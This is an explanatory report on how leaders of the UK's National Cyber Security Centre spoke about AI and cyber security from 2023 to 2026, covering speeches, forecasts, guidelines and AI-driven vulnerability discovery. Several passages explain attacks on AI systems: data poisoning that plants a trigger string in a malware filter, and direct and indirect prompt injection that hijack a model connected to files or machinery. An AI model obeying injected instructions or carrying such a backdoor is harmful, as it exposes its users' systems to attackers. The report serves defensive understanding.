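# What the leaders of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said about AI, 2023 to 2026

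## The NCSC and its first speeches on AI, 2023

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the government created it in 2016 by combining parts of GCHQ, the security service MI5 and other bodies. The NCSC says it advises businesses, public bodies and individuals, responds to cyber attacks, and leads the country's defence against hostile states and criminals. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot fine a company or order a software maker to change a product. Its leaders have to persuade people instead, and they do much of that in speeches. They speak regularly at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, which the NCSC hosts.

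AI became a prominent subject for the NCSC's leaders in 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Attackers can target an AI system, as they can any other technology, and they can also use one to attack other targets. In 2023 the NCSC's leaders talked mostly about protecting AI systems.

Most of the NCSC's public statements on AI have come from three chief executives and one chief technology officer. Lindy Cameron led the agency in 2023, and Felicity Oswald was interim chief executive for much of 2024. Richard Horne, who had run the cyber security practice at the accountancy firm PwC UK, according to The Record, took over in October 2024. In his first speech in the job, he warned that the country underestimated the threat of cyber-attacks, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head*. He still held the post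 in November 2026, when he spoke at the launch of the agency's annual review (*Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse joined as the agency's first chief technology officer in late October 2023, after 27 years in the industry, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency announces Ollie Whitehouse as its first ever CTO*.

### The probability yardstick

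Besides speeches, the NCSC publishes written forecasts of how AI will affect the cyber threat. In these forecasts, words such as "likely" have fixed meanings taken from the UK intelligence community's probability yardstick, which the government set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
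| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who puts a chance at about 22% has to choose the range above or the range below. Lay readers are most likely to misread "realistic possibility", which sounds like a vague caution but means a chance only a little below even. Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how solid the evidence and reasoning are.

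NCSC Assessment, the unit that writes the forecasts, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. Its latest forecast on this subject, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. A chief executive giving a speech, or a member of staff writing a blog post, may use the same words more loosely.

### A blog post in March, a speech about China in April

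The speeches followed a blog post, *ChatGPT and large language models*, published on 14 March 2023. In it, two of the agency's technical directors, David C and Paul J, discussed the risks of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers make an LLM by running an algorithm over an enormous body of text to turn the relationships between words into a probability model. When a user types a question, or prompt, the model uses those relationships to produce an answer. David C and Paul J thought the results were impressive, but they also described serious flaws: LLMs state false things as fact, can be biased, and follow leading questions, and users can coax them into producing toxic content.

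David C and Paul J were concerned that the company running a model could read and store every prompt, and would almost certainly use the prompts to develop the service. The company might also leak them, lose them to a hacker, or one day pass to an owner with different views on privacy. They thought people were wrong to fear that a model would learn a secret from one user's prompt and repeat it to another, because the models of early 2023 did not automatically learn from users' prompts. They added that a prompt can be sensitive simply because of who wrote it, such as when a chief executive asks how best to lay off an employee. They advised people to put nothing into a public LLM that would cause trouble if it came out.

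The two directors were fairly relaxed about criminal use of LLMs. An LLM's output looked convincing whether or not it was right, so it mainly helped people who could check it. Experts could save time on simple tasks, but writing complex malicious software (malware) by hand was still quicker than correcting an LLM's code. Novices could not check the output, so the directors saw only a "low risk" of a less skilled attacker producing highly capable malware. They did expect phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to become more convincing, and attackers to try techniques they had not used before.

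The trade press took this as reassurance, which was fair for the near term. Infosecurity Magazine's headline was *NCSC Calms Fears Over ChatGPT Threat*. "Low risk" has no percentage attached, because it is not a term on the yardstick. David C and Paul J also wrote that the trade-off between writing malware and checking it would change as LLMs improved. The judgement applied to the models of March 2023, and the NCSC has since replaced it with formal forecasts.

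Cameron's speech opening CYBERUK in Belfast on 19 April 2023 mentioned AI but was mainly about China. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023) reports that she named AI and quantum computing together as emerging technologies, in a list of challenges that also included insecure hardware and software design and the rise of China. She said Beijing wanted global technological supremacy, not just parity with the West. She pointed to Chinese laws that make researchers report vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use) to the state before they tell anyone else. She worried that within ten years the West might depend on Chinese technology that it could not properly secure. Computing's *Western cybersecurity must advance to counter China's cyberspace progress, says NCSC director* covered the same speech without mentioning AI.

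### The Chatham House speech

The NCSC devoted a speech to AI on 14 June 2023, at a conference held by Chatham House, a foreign affairs think tank in London. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023) lists it among the year's events as a major speech on building security into AI.

Cameron began the address, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House* (2023), with the internet of the 1990s. She said people then generally assumed that internet users would behave responsibly, and few thought much about security. Thirty years later, hostile states and criminals were still exploiting vulnerabilities that had been there from the start, and much of today's digital infrastructure therefore rested on flawed foundations. She thought AI could develop the same problem, because security tends to come second when development is fast.

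She concluded that society could not rely on adding security to AI later, or expect individual users to carry the risk alone. She therefore argued that the companies that make and sell the technology should take more responsibility from the outset for the security of their products and supply chains. Their developers had to predict attacks and find ways to limit their effects, or they would design vulnerabilities into future systems.

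This approach is called "secure by design". The maker builds security into a product from the start instead of leaving it to users or later repairs. Cameron credited the idea to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it applied to software in general before anyone in the NCSC applied it to AI. Eleanor Ludlam, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, remarked that EU data protection law already contained equivalent duties. That is true for personal data, which is what the law covers, but somebody can sabotage an AI system without touching any.

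Cameron then gave three priorities for the NCSC. It would help organisations using AI understand and reduce the risks, help defenders get the most out of AI, and work out how hostile states and criminals were using AI and how to disrupt them.

Most of her technical examples concerned the risks to users. One was the manipulation of training data, which specialists call data poisoning. A machine learning system works out its own rules from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the rules. Suppose a company trains a filter to recognise malware, and an attacker adds malicious files to the training data that are labelled "harmless" and all contain the same odd string of characters. The filter learns to associate the string with harmless files. It passes its tests, but afterwards it lets through anything containing that string. Cameron called such attacks an entirely new category,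 which they were for an audience used to ordinary software.

She also repeated the March warning about staff who type confidential information into prompts, and she raised what she called a lack of explainability, meaning that even the people who build LLMs do not fully know what happens inside them. This is a security problem because a reviewer who cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer has trouble predicting what it will do when someone tries to mislead it.

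Cameron gave less detail on the other two priorities, defence and adversaries. She said AI could greatly improve the speed and accuracy with which defenders detect and respond to threats, but gave no figures. She said China was positioning itself to lead the world in AI and, if it succeeded, would use that lead to secure a dominant role in global affairs. She also said LLMs lowered the barrier to some attacks, such as spear-phishing, in which a fraudulent email is written for a particular target. A foreign attacker with poor English could now write such an email convincingly. David C and Paul J had expected much the same in March. Near the end, she complained that "dystopian hype" about AI could distract people from the practical work of securing it.

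### How far the internet comparison holds

Cameron's case relies heavily on the comparison with the early internet, and the comparison holds for incentives. AI companies now, like internet start-ups then, gain at once from releasing a product early, while the harm from a weak design comes later and falls mostly on other people. The comparison also holds for much of the technology. An AI system is a trained model surrounded by ordinary software, with passwords and servers, and that part fails in the usual ways. The NCSC made this point in a post of August 2023, reminding developers that the fundamentals of cyber security still apply to machine learning.

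Flaws in a trained model are harder to fix. In an ordinary program, a vulnerability is usually in particular lines of code, and programmers can correct those lines and release the fix as a software update, or patch. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, so there is no faulty line to correct. Its developers can retrain it or filter its inputs and outputs, then test whether the bad behaviour has become rarer, but they can seldom show that it has gone.

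One example of the difficulty is prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes an input that makes an LLM behave in a way its maker did not intend. It works because the model receives its maker's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of words, so a sentence in a web page can act as a command. According to the same NCSC post, the attack could produce offensive content, leak secrets, or have unintended consequences in a connected system that accepts the model's output unchecked. Infosecurity Magazine quoted another NCSC warning from that summer, that the technology community "doesn't yet fully understand" what LLMs can do or where they are vulnerable.

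"Build it in from the start" has to mean something slightly different for a model than for an internet protocol. The internet's designers could have included more encryption and stricter identity checks. In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to train a model to resist every prompt injection, so designers' real choices were about the system around the model, namely what data the model could read and what actions it could trigger.

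In one respect, though, AI is easier to fix later than Cameron's comparison implies. Internet protocols last for decades because millions of machines depend on them, whereas a company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user overnight. The products and office routines that other organisations have built on top of the model will probably be harder to change.

The comparison also leaves out attacks carried out with AI. Secure by design protects an AI system from attackers, but it does little to stop an attacker from using a secure AI system against someone else's old software. In 2023 Cameron said little about attackers' use of AI beyond phishing.

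### The Guidelines of November 2023

Within six months of the speech, on 27 November 2023, the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. In its announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC recalled Cameron's warning about retrofitting and presented the Guidelines as a response to it. The launch came a few weeks after the UK's AI Safety Summit. Claire W wrote for the NCSC, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, that participants at the summit had stressed the same secure by design approach.

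Agencies from 18 countries signed: the G7 members (the US, the UK, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Nigeria. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations in all. China, the subject of Cameron's April speech, did not sign. Seventeen companies and research bodies contributed, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some companies helped write advice they would have to follow.

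The central rule is a more exact version of the duty Cameron placed on vendors. It applies to the "provider", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. NCSC and CISA reasoned that users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge a system's risks, so the provider of each component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell its users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is both a user of that model and a provider to its own customers.

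The detailed advice follows the life of a system through four stages:

- **Design.** Developers should first ask whether the task needs AI at all. They should work out who might attack the system and how, and limit the actions that an AI component can trigger. They should treat a model from outside as untrusted code, because loading one can let an attacker run programs on the machine.
- **Development.** They should vet suppliers and document their data, models and prompts. They should also keep track of technical debt, the accumulated cost of engineering shortcuts, which NCSC and CISA expected to be high in AI because development is quick and settled standards are few.
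- **Deployment.** They should protect the model from theft and tampering, and plan for incidents. They should release a system only after security tests such as red teaming, in which friendly experts attack it, and give customers good security logs at no extra charge.
- **Operation and maintenance.** They should watch what goes into the system and how it behaves, and install updates automatically by default. They should treat a major update like a new version, since a change to the data, the model or the prompts can change what the system does.

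Much of this is good practice for any software, and NCSC and CISA said they had aligned it with existing frameworks. The advice to limit a component's actions and keep monitoring its behaviour partly addresses the problem specific to trained models, because it does not depend on the developer being able to make the model itself safe.

Insurance Journal (2023) described the agreement as non-binding and mostly general, and noted that it did not address which uses of AI are appropriate or how companies gather their data. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, still thought it mattered that so many countries had endorsed the idea of putting security before features and speed to market. Chris Hughes, a security adviser at the software company Endor Labs, objected in Redmondmag's *AI Secure by Default Agreement Signed by 18 Countries* (2023) that the document listed many things suppliers "should"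 do and nothing they "must" do, so they could choose whether to follow it.

Hughes was right about the weakness, and the NCSC, as an adviser, had no power to fix it. By May 2025 the NCSC had also produced an AI Cyber Security Code of Practice with the government's technology department, as the basis for a planned international standard. That month it still judged that AI developers would "almost certainly" put speed ahead of sufficient security, which on the yardstick means a probability of about 95% or more.

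## Optimism about defence and the warning of a digital divide, 2024 to 2025

The Guidelines of November 2023 dealt with attacks on AI systems. In January 2024 the NCSC turned to attackers who use AI against other targets. By the middle of 2025 it had said that AI would help defenders more than attackers, and that organisations that failed to keep up would be in greater danger. These claims are compatible, but the agency published a good deal of reasoning for the warning and very little for the optimism.

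### The forecast of January 2024

On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving attackers' existing methods. It said attackers of every kind, from states to amateurs, were already using AI to some extent.

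An attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, or researching the target, and AI can make the search for vulnerable devices quicker and more precise. The next step is often social engineering, or manipulating someone into giving up information or access. Generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video) was already making phishing emails more convincing, as Cameron had warned, and the NCSC thought that even people who understood security would struggle to tell a real password reset request from a fake one. Finally, an attacker who has copied a company's files has to find the valuable ones, and a model that summarises documents quickly makes that easier.

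The analysts also estimated how much different attackers would gain at each stage. They graded the gains in words, shown as numbers in the table: 0 for no uplift, 1 for minimal, 2 for moderate, 3 for plain "uplift" and 4 for significant.

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Novice hackers and opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
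| Researching the target | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceiving people and getting passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 (from a low base) |
| Making malware and exploits | Some gain is a realistic possibility | 1 | 2 (from a low base) |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying data out | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The largest gain was for novices, in phishing, because they started with so little skill. The row on malware and exploits is hard to reconcile with the accompanying text, where the analysts wrote that any gain in writing malware and exploits was "highly likely" to go only to attackers who were already capable. Perhaps they were thinking of novices who buy tools, since they also judged it "almost certain" that capable groups would sell AI-enabled ones.

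The analysts assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in AI during the two years of the forecast. They expected defenders' use of AI to offset the harm through better detection and better-designed products, but they did not know by how much and wrote that "more work is required" to find out.

### Oswald's claim at CYBERUK 2024

Four months later, at CYBERUK in Birmingham in May 2024, Felicity Oswald, then interim chief executive, sounded much surer. She said the net benefit of AI to cyber security would "far outstretch any adversary's gain in their offensive capability". The quotation comes from Siân John (2024), in *NCC Group reflections from CYBERUK 2024*. John is chief technology officer of NCC Group, a security company that sponsored the conference.

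Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ and Oswald's superior, was more guarded at the same event. She said in her keynote, *CYBERUK 2024* (2024), that GCHQ was using AI to strengthen its protection against cyber threats, but that fraudsters were using it to draft phishing emails and others were using it to improve ransomware, the malware that criminals use to lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment. She did not say whether attackers or defenders were gaining more.

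There are plausible reasons to think defenders might gain more from AI than attackers. The NCSC had mentioned some of them in January: AI can help spot attacks, sort urgent alerts from trivial ones and pick out malicious emails. It can also help programmers find and fix flaws in their own code. Defenders have an advantage here because a software company can examine its code before anyone else sees the product, and one fix then protects every customer from attackers who find the same flaw later.

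However, that advantage disappears if the company does not look for flaws, and it shrinks if the company finds the flaw after release and its customers are slow to install the patch. An attacker can also run the same kind of tool over the same software. Which effect is larger depends on figures such as how many flaws each side finds and how quickly defenders fix them, and the NCSC published none. Oswald's remark, as John reports it, also had no date or term from the probability yardstick. She may have meant the long run, in which case events in 2025 or 2026 could not prove her wrong.

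The NCSC repeated the claim in slightly milder form in December 2024. In a press release, *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* (2024), it said that applying AI to cyber defence would "exceed the uplift" in adversaries' capability. It attributed this to its new Annual Review and again offered no evidence.

The chapter on threats in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) is much gloomier. The agency wrote that the strategic advantage defenders had historically enjoyed in cyberspace was "diminishing". It thought that AI would almost certainly make the threat more complex, and that models available to anyone would make every type of attacker more efficient. These statements do not strictly contradict the press release, because defenders could lose ground for reasons other than AI. But the press release alone gives a rosier picture than the chapter supports.

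### Horne's "widening gap"

Richard Horne launched that Review on 3 December 2024, in his first major speech as chief executive. Horne (2024) said in *NCSC CEO's speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review* that the severity of the risk facing the country was "widely underestimated". He said he had been struck most since taking the job by a "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's exposure to it on one side, and its defences on the other.

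He did not mention AI. He blamed Russian aggression, Chinese ambition, criminals and the country's growing dependence on technology. His examples were the ransomware attacks on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the National Health Service, and on the British Library. He did mention "AI-enabled intrusion" in passing in his written foreword to the Review.

The speech matters to the argument about AI because Horne explained why defences were weak. He said the NCSC had published plenty of advice, but too few organisations followed it. He pointed to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme built on five basic technical controls. Insurers had found that organisations with those controls were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance, though some of that difference probably reflects the sort of organisation that chooses to join. The scheme was ten years old, and according to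 the NCSC it had awarded fewer than 34,000 certificates in the past year, in a country with millions of organisations. The agency concluded that raising resilience across the economy was "not a technical challenge".

If that is right, it weakens the case for optimism. AI might give defenders excellent new tools, but organisations that have not adopted a cheap, well-known set of controls in ten years are unlikely to adopt the new tools quickly.

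### CYBERUK 2025 and the forecast to 2027

The next CYBERUK opened in Manchester on 7 May 2025, shortly after cyber attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. Horne's keynote was again mostly about states and criminals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Nationally Significant" Cyber-Attacks Have Doubled, UK's NCSC Reports* (2025), he said serious incidents had doubled from the year before and named China as the biggest cyber threat to the UK. He also described a "direct connection" between Russian cyber attacks and physical threats in Britain, and called ransomware probably the most pressing threat. The article contains nothing about AI.

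Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, told the conference that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment of how AI would affect cyber attacks (McFadden, 2025, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*). He said British security systems would stay secure only if they kept pace with what adversaries were doing.

The document was the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Its main judgements, with the percentages from the yardstick, were:

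| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certain | about 95% or more |
| The time between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks on it will shrink further | Almost certain | about 95% or more |
| The most significant development will be AI that helps find flaws and write exploits | Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
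| A wider range of states and other groups will get AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay as they are | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | up to about 5% |
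| A divide will open between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that are more vulnerable | Almost certain | about 95% or more |

In January 2024 the NCSC's analysts thought AI would mainly help attackers deceive people, and that finding flaws and writing exploits would still depend on human experts. By May 2025 they expected the most important advances in that work. Attackers already needed only days to start using a newly disclosed flaw, and the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that this pressure would increase the threat to critical national infrastructure, the systems behind essential services such as energy and water. It was particularly worried about poorly protected operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery.

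The analysts believed that advanced attacks would still need skilled people until 2027, but by calling the alternative "unlikely" they left roughly a one-in-four to one-in-three chance that they were wrong. They also warned that "technical surprise is likely". The NCSC replaced this forecast in 2026.

The much-quoted judgement that developers would "almost certainly" put speed before sufficient security comes from the NCSC's press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, which wrongly attributed it to the assessment. In the assessment, the analysts wrote only that "there is a risk" of this, a phrase that is not on the probability yardstick. They did judge it almost certain that insufficient security would give attackers more opportunities, which is a much safer claim.

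### What the divide adds

The NCSC derived the digital divide from simple arithmetic. If the chance that everyone will have AI defences by 2027 is at most about 5%, the chance that somebody will go without is at least about 95%. That judgement is close to a truism, since hardly any technology reaches everyone in two years. The substance is in the words "a large proportion", but the NCSC did not say how large.

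A made-up example shows how Oswald's optimism is compatible with a digital divide. Suppose 100 firms each have a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, so about ten suffer one. Sixty of them then adopt AI defences, and their risk falls to 4%. Attackers also adopt AI, and the risk to the other forty rises to 15%. The expected number of breaches falls to 8.4, so defenders as a group have gained, although forty firms are worse off. If the risk to those forty rises to 20% instead, the expected number is 10.4 and attackers have gained overall. Oswald's claim therefore depends partly on how many organisations are left behind and how much attackers' use of AI raises the risk to them, neither of which the NCSC estimated.

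Firms that fall behind on AI can also endanger those that adopt it. A hospital with excellent defences, for example, may depend on a small supplier with poor ones. An NCSC spokesperson told the technology news site The Register that organisations that fall behind risk becoming "points of further fragility within supply chains" (Jones, 2025).

Keeping pace also brings risks. The NCSC judged that the spread of AI through British technology, particularly critical national infrastructure, almost certainly gave attackers more to target. It listed prompt injection among the methods they could already use, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will later read for another user, who may never see them. If the model has access to company files or machinery, a successful injection can give the attacker access to those too. An organisation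 that bought an AI assistant to improve its defences could therefore become easier to attack if it connected the assistant to all its systems.

At CYBERUK, Peter Garraghan, a Lancaster University professor who runs the AI security company Mindgard, tried to gauge how well organisations understood this. Jones reports that Garraghan asked an audience of about 200 how many had banned generative AI at work, and three people raised their hands. When he asked how many had a good grasp of the security risks, no one raised a hand. The response is notable because the conference was full of security specialists, though a show of hands is weak evidence and Garraghan sells help with the problem. He also described how his company had broken into a candle shop's chatbot during an authorised test.

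### Whitehouse on the market

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had an explanation for why secure technology was so scarce. In his keynote at CYBERUK 2024, as John summarises it, he said that companies around the world know how to build secure technology but the market gives them no incentive to do it. He wanted to move away from a "thousand band-aid" approach, in which everyone keeps patching over the symptoms. (Whitehouse used to work for NCC Group, John's company.)

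An unsigned essay in the NCSC's 2024 review describes the economics of product security. Buyers usually know less than sellers about how secure a product is, so they choose on price and features, which they can see. A company that spends an extra six months on security reaches the market late with a product that looks no better than its rivals'. When a weak product fails, its customers and the wider public bear most of the losses. Some companies charge extra for basic protections such as a second login check or access to security logs.

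This supports secure by design better than Cameron's appeal to responsibility did in 2023. Memory safety flaws, for example, let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory that a program should not touch. A manufacturer can patch these flaws one at a time for years, with every customer having to install every patch, or it can rewrite the product so that such flaws become impossible. Rewriting is better for society and probably cheaper overall, but the manufacturer pays for it while its customers get most of the savings.

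The NCSC proposed four ways to change the incentives: legal liability for defective products, financial rewards for good ones, more transparency about security, and agreement on a common baseline. It compared security features to the three-point seat belt, whose patent Volvo gave away because it chose not to compete on safety. The comparison supports regulation better than it supports an argument about markets, because governments later made carmakers fit seat belts.

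AI makes the incentives worse because, as the analysts pointed out in 2025, companies racing to release the leading model have even more reason to hurry. Liability is also harder to define. A court could reasonably call a well-known memory flaw a defect, but a developer who cannot train a model to resist every prompt injection has not necessarily been careless. A fairer test might be whether the developer limited what the model could do if a prompt injection succeeded.

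The NCSC itself could do most about transparency. At CYBERUK 2025, its director for national resilience, Jonathon Ellison, announced new cyber resilience test facilities, according to ISC2's *CYBERUK 2025 Cybersecurity Resilience* (2025). The agency planned for private companies to run the facilities and assess internet-connected products, including how manufacturers develop and maintain them, against its principles. Buyers could then compare products on evidence, and manufacturers that had spent money on security would have results to show them.

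The NCSC still relied partly on goodwill to help organisations that could not keep up on their own, which is a weak safeguard if Whitehouse was right about the market. Its spokesperson told Jones that market incentives "need to exist" and that it expected the largest technology companies to "deliver on their corporate social responsibility" towards customers most in need.

### From guidelines to an international standard

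Government policy moved slowly towards Whitehouse's position. At CYBERUK 2024 the technology minister Saqib Bhatti said it was unreasonable to expect people to protect themselves against every threat. John reports that Bhatti announced two codes of practice, one for companies that sell software and one for the cyber security of AI. NCC Group was among the companies that helped develop them.

In early 2025 the government announced the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which was based on the 2023 Guidelines. The NCSC wrote it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to help organisations develop and deploy AI systems securely. The Code was voluntary, so Chris Hughes's complaint that suppliers could choose whether to follow the Guidelines also applied to it. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have more force, but McFadden described its powers as covering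 "regulated organisations", a much smaller group than everyone who makes or sells AI.

The government responded by planning to make the Code the basis of a global standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which writes technical standards for the communications industry. An ETSI standard does not automatically become law, but a hospital can write one into a contract, an auditor can check a supplier against it, and a company that sells in several countries can work to a single set of requirements. If buyers ask for the standard, it would create the kinds of market pressure Whitehouse wanted.

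The government also paid for research into problems that no standard could yet solve. In Manchester, McFadden promised another £7 million over the next financial year for the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private partnership he had launched in 2024. The laboratory was already funding ten doctoral students at Oxford, nine researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, and work at eight other universities. The American technology company Cisco had agreed to join.

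At CYBERUK in Glasgow in April 2026, Horne presented the newly published international standard for AI security as a global benchmark, according to techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there's no excuse* (2026).

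## AI that finds software flaws: the warnings of spring 2026

By the time Horne spoke in Glasgow on 22 April 2026, news about AI and security was mostly about flaws in ordinary software. About two weeks earlier, the American company Anthropic had announced Mythos, an AI model that it said was far better than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic shared Mythos only with selected companies and organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Over the next two months, the NCSC's leaders still said that AI could eventually help defenders, but they now expected a difficult period first.

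### What Mythos could do

Finding a serious flaw in a well-tested program used to take a skilled person weeks or months. A model can search many programs at once, and its owner can speed up the search by paying for more computing. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw for which no patch exists, usually because the maker does not know about it. Some of the flaws had escaped human experts and automated tools for more than twenty years.

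The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, checked Anthropic's claims independently. It had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models. Mythos completed the hardest test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI called Mythos more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed. It also stressed that the simulated network had no security team, monitoring tools or penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result did not show how Mythos would do against a well-defended company.

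The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* quotes Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive and now a professor at Oxford, who compared Mythos to a striker who scores freely when there is no goalkeeper. It also quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who cautioned that early claims might overstate the immediate threat. These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos could have broken into a bank by itself in April 2026. They matter less to the search for flaws, because an attacker can study a copy of a program without any defender watching.

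The NCSC had expected advances of this kind since its forecast of May 2025.

### Horne's article and keynote

Horne first responded in an article on the NCSC's website, where he wrote that frontier AI would make it easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, he thought the long-term effect could be good if suppliers used the same tools to find and fix weaknesses throughout a product's life, but he expected immediate risks. The article was published alongside an open letter of 15 April to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*. In the letter, technology secretary Liz Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do the same work.

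A week later, in his CYBERUK keynote, he described a "perfect storm" of fast, AI-driven technological change and rising geopolitical tension. The NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, and hostile governments were now behind most of them, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). He said China's intelligence and military agencies showed an "eye-watering level of sophistication", and that Russia was using techniques from the war in Ukraine against other countries.

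Four a week is about 208 a year, almost the same as the 204 incidents in the NCSC's annual review of October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'* reports that Horne called the number "fairly steady". His warning about AI was a prediction, and he did not claim that AI had already increased the number of serious incidents.

He expected AI to expose organisations that had neglected the basics. In the passages printed in ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026), he named three kinds: suppliers that ship code with significant vulnerabilities, organisations that patch slowly or incompletely, and those that put off replacing old systems. The same day he told Sky News that models such as Mythos were "warning shots" and that organisations had to act with "10 times urgency". He did not consider AI a national security threat at that point, because the new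 models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*).

Horne was right that the flaws were already there, but he understated the change by saying "just". A twenty-year-old flaw does little harm until somebody finds it, so making flaws easier to find raises the risk even if the attack that follows uses an old method. Customers also cannot patch a flaw that their supplier does not know about. They can still limit the damage by keeping systems off the internet where possible and watching for intruders, both of which Horne recommended.

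In the keynote he also said AI could be a "net positive" for cyber defence, provided that people "embrace it, secure it and shape it". The BBC, in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*, took this to mean that somebody must prevent the technology's misuse. The NCSC cannot ensure this itself. In April 2026 it depended on Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, and such a restriction helps only until another developer makes an equally capable model available to everyone.

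### Jarvis asks the AI companies for help

Jarvis, speaking at the same conference, said AI was finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them. He welcomed the defensive products that AI companies were bringing to market but thought they would not be enough for critical national infrastructure. He said the government would need to build national-scale AI defences that could autonomously find and deal with vulnerabilities in the most important networks.

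He asked the frontier AI companies to develop these defences jointly with the government. He said the companies had the engineers and speed, while the government had classified intelligence about the threat that no company could match. But he named no partner, budget or date for the project, and promised a formal agenda "in due course". Any such system would also have to change software in power stations and hospitals without disrupting their operations, which is harder than finding the flaws.

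Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience, to fund practical help for small and medium-sized businesses and work in priority areas. He also asked every major organisation to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, due to launch that summer. Signatories would make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials certificates. The government would list them online as examples of good practice. The supplier requirement could matter most, because a small supplier that has ignored government advice for ten years may still act if its biggest customer requires it.

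### The patch wave

Whitehouse gave the most specific warning of the spring in a blog post on 1 May. He told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix newly disclosed vulnerabilities. He expected a "forced correction" of the technical debt in all kinds of software, including commercial, open source and online services.

There is a lot of debt to correct. NCSC research found that defects per line of code have stayed roughly constant while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. At that rate, the number of defects also doubles every 42 months and grows eightfold in ten and a half years.

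The wave begins when suppliers use AI to find old flaws in their own products in quick succession. They then release many fixes close together. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* explains that suppliers had a head start in spring 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their best flaw-finding models from the public but letting software makers use them.

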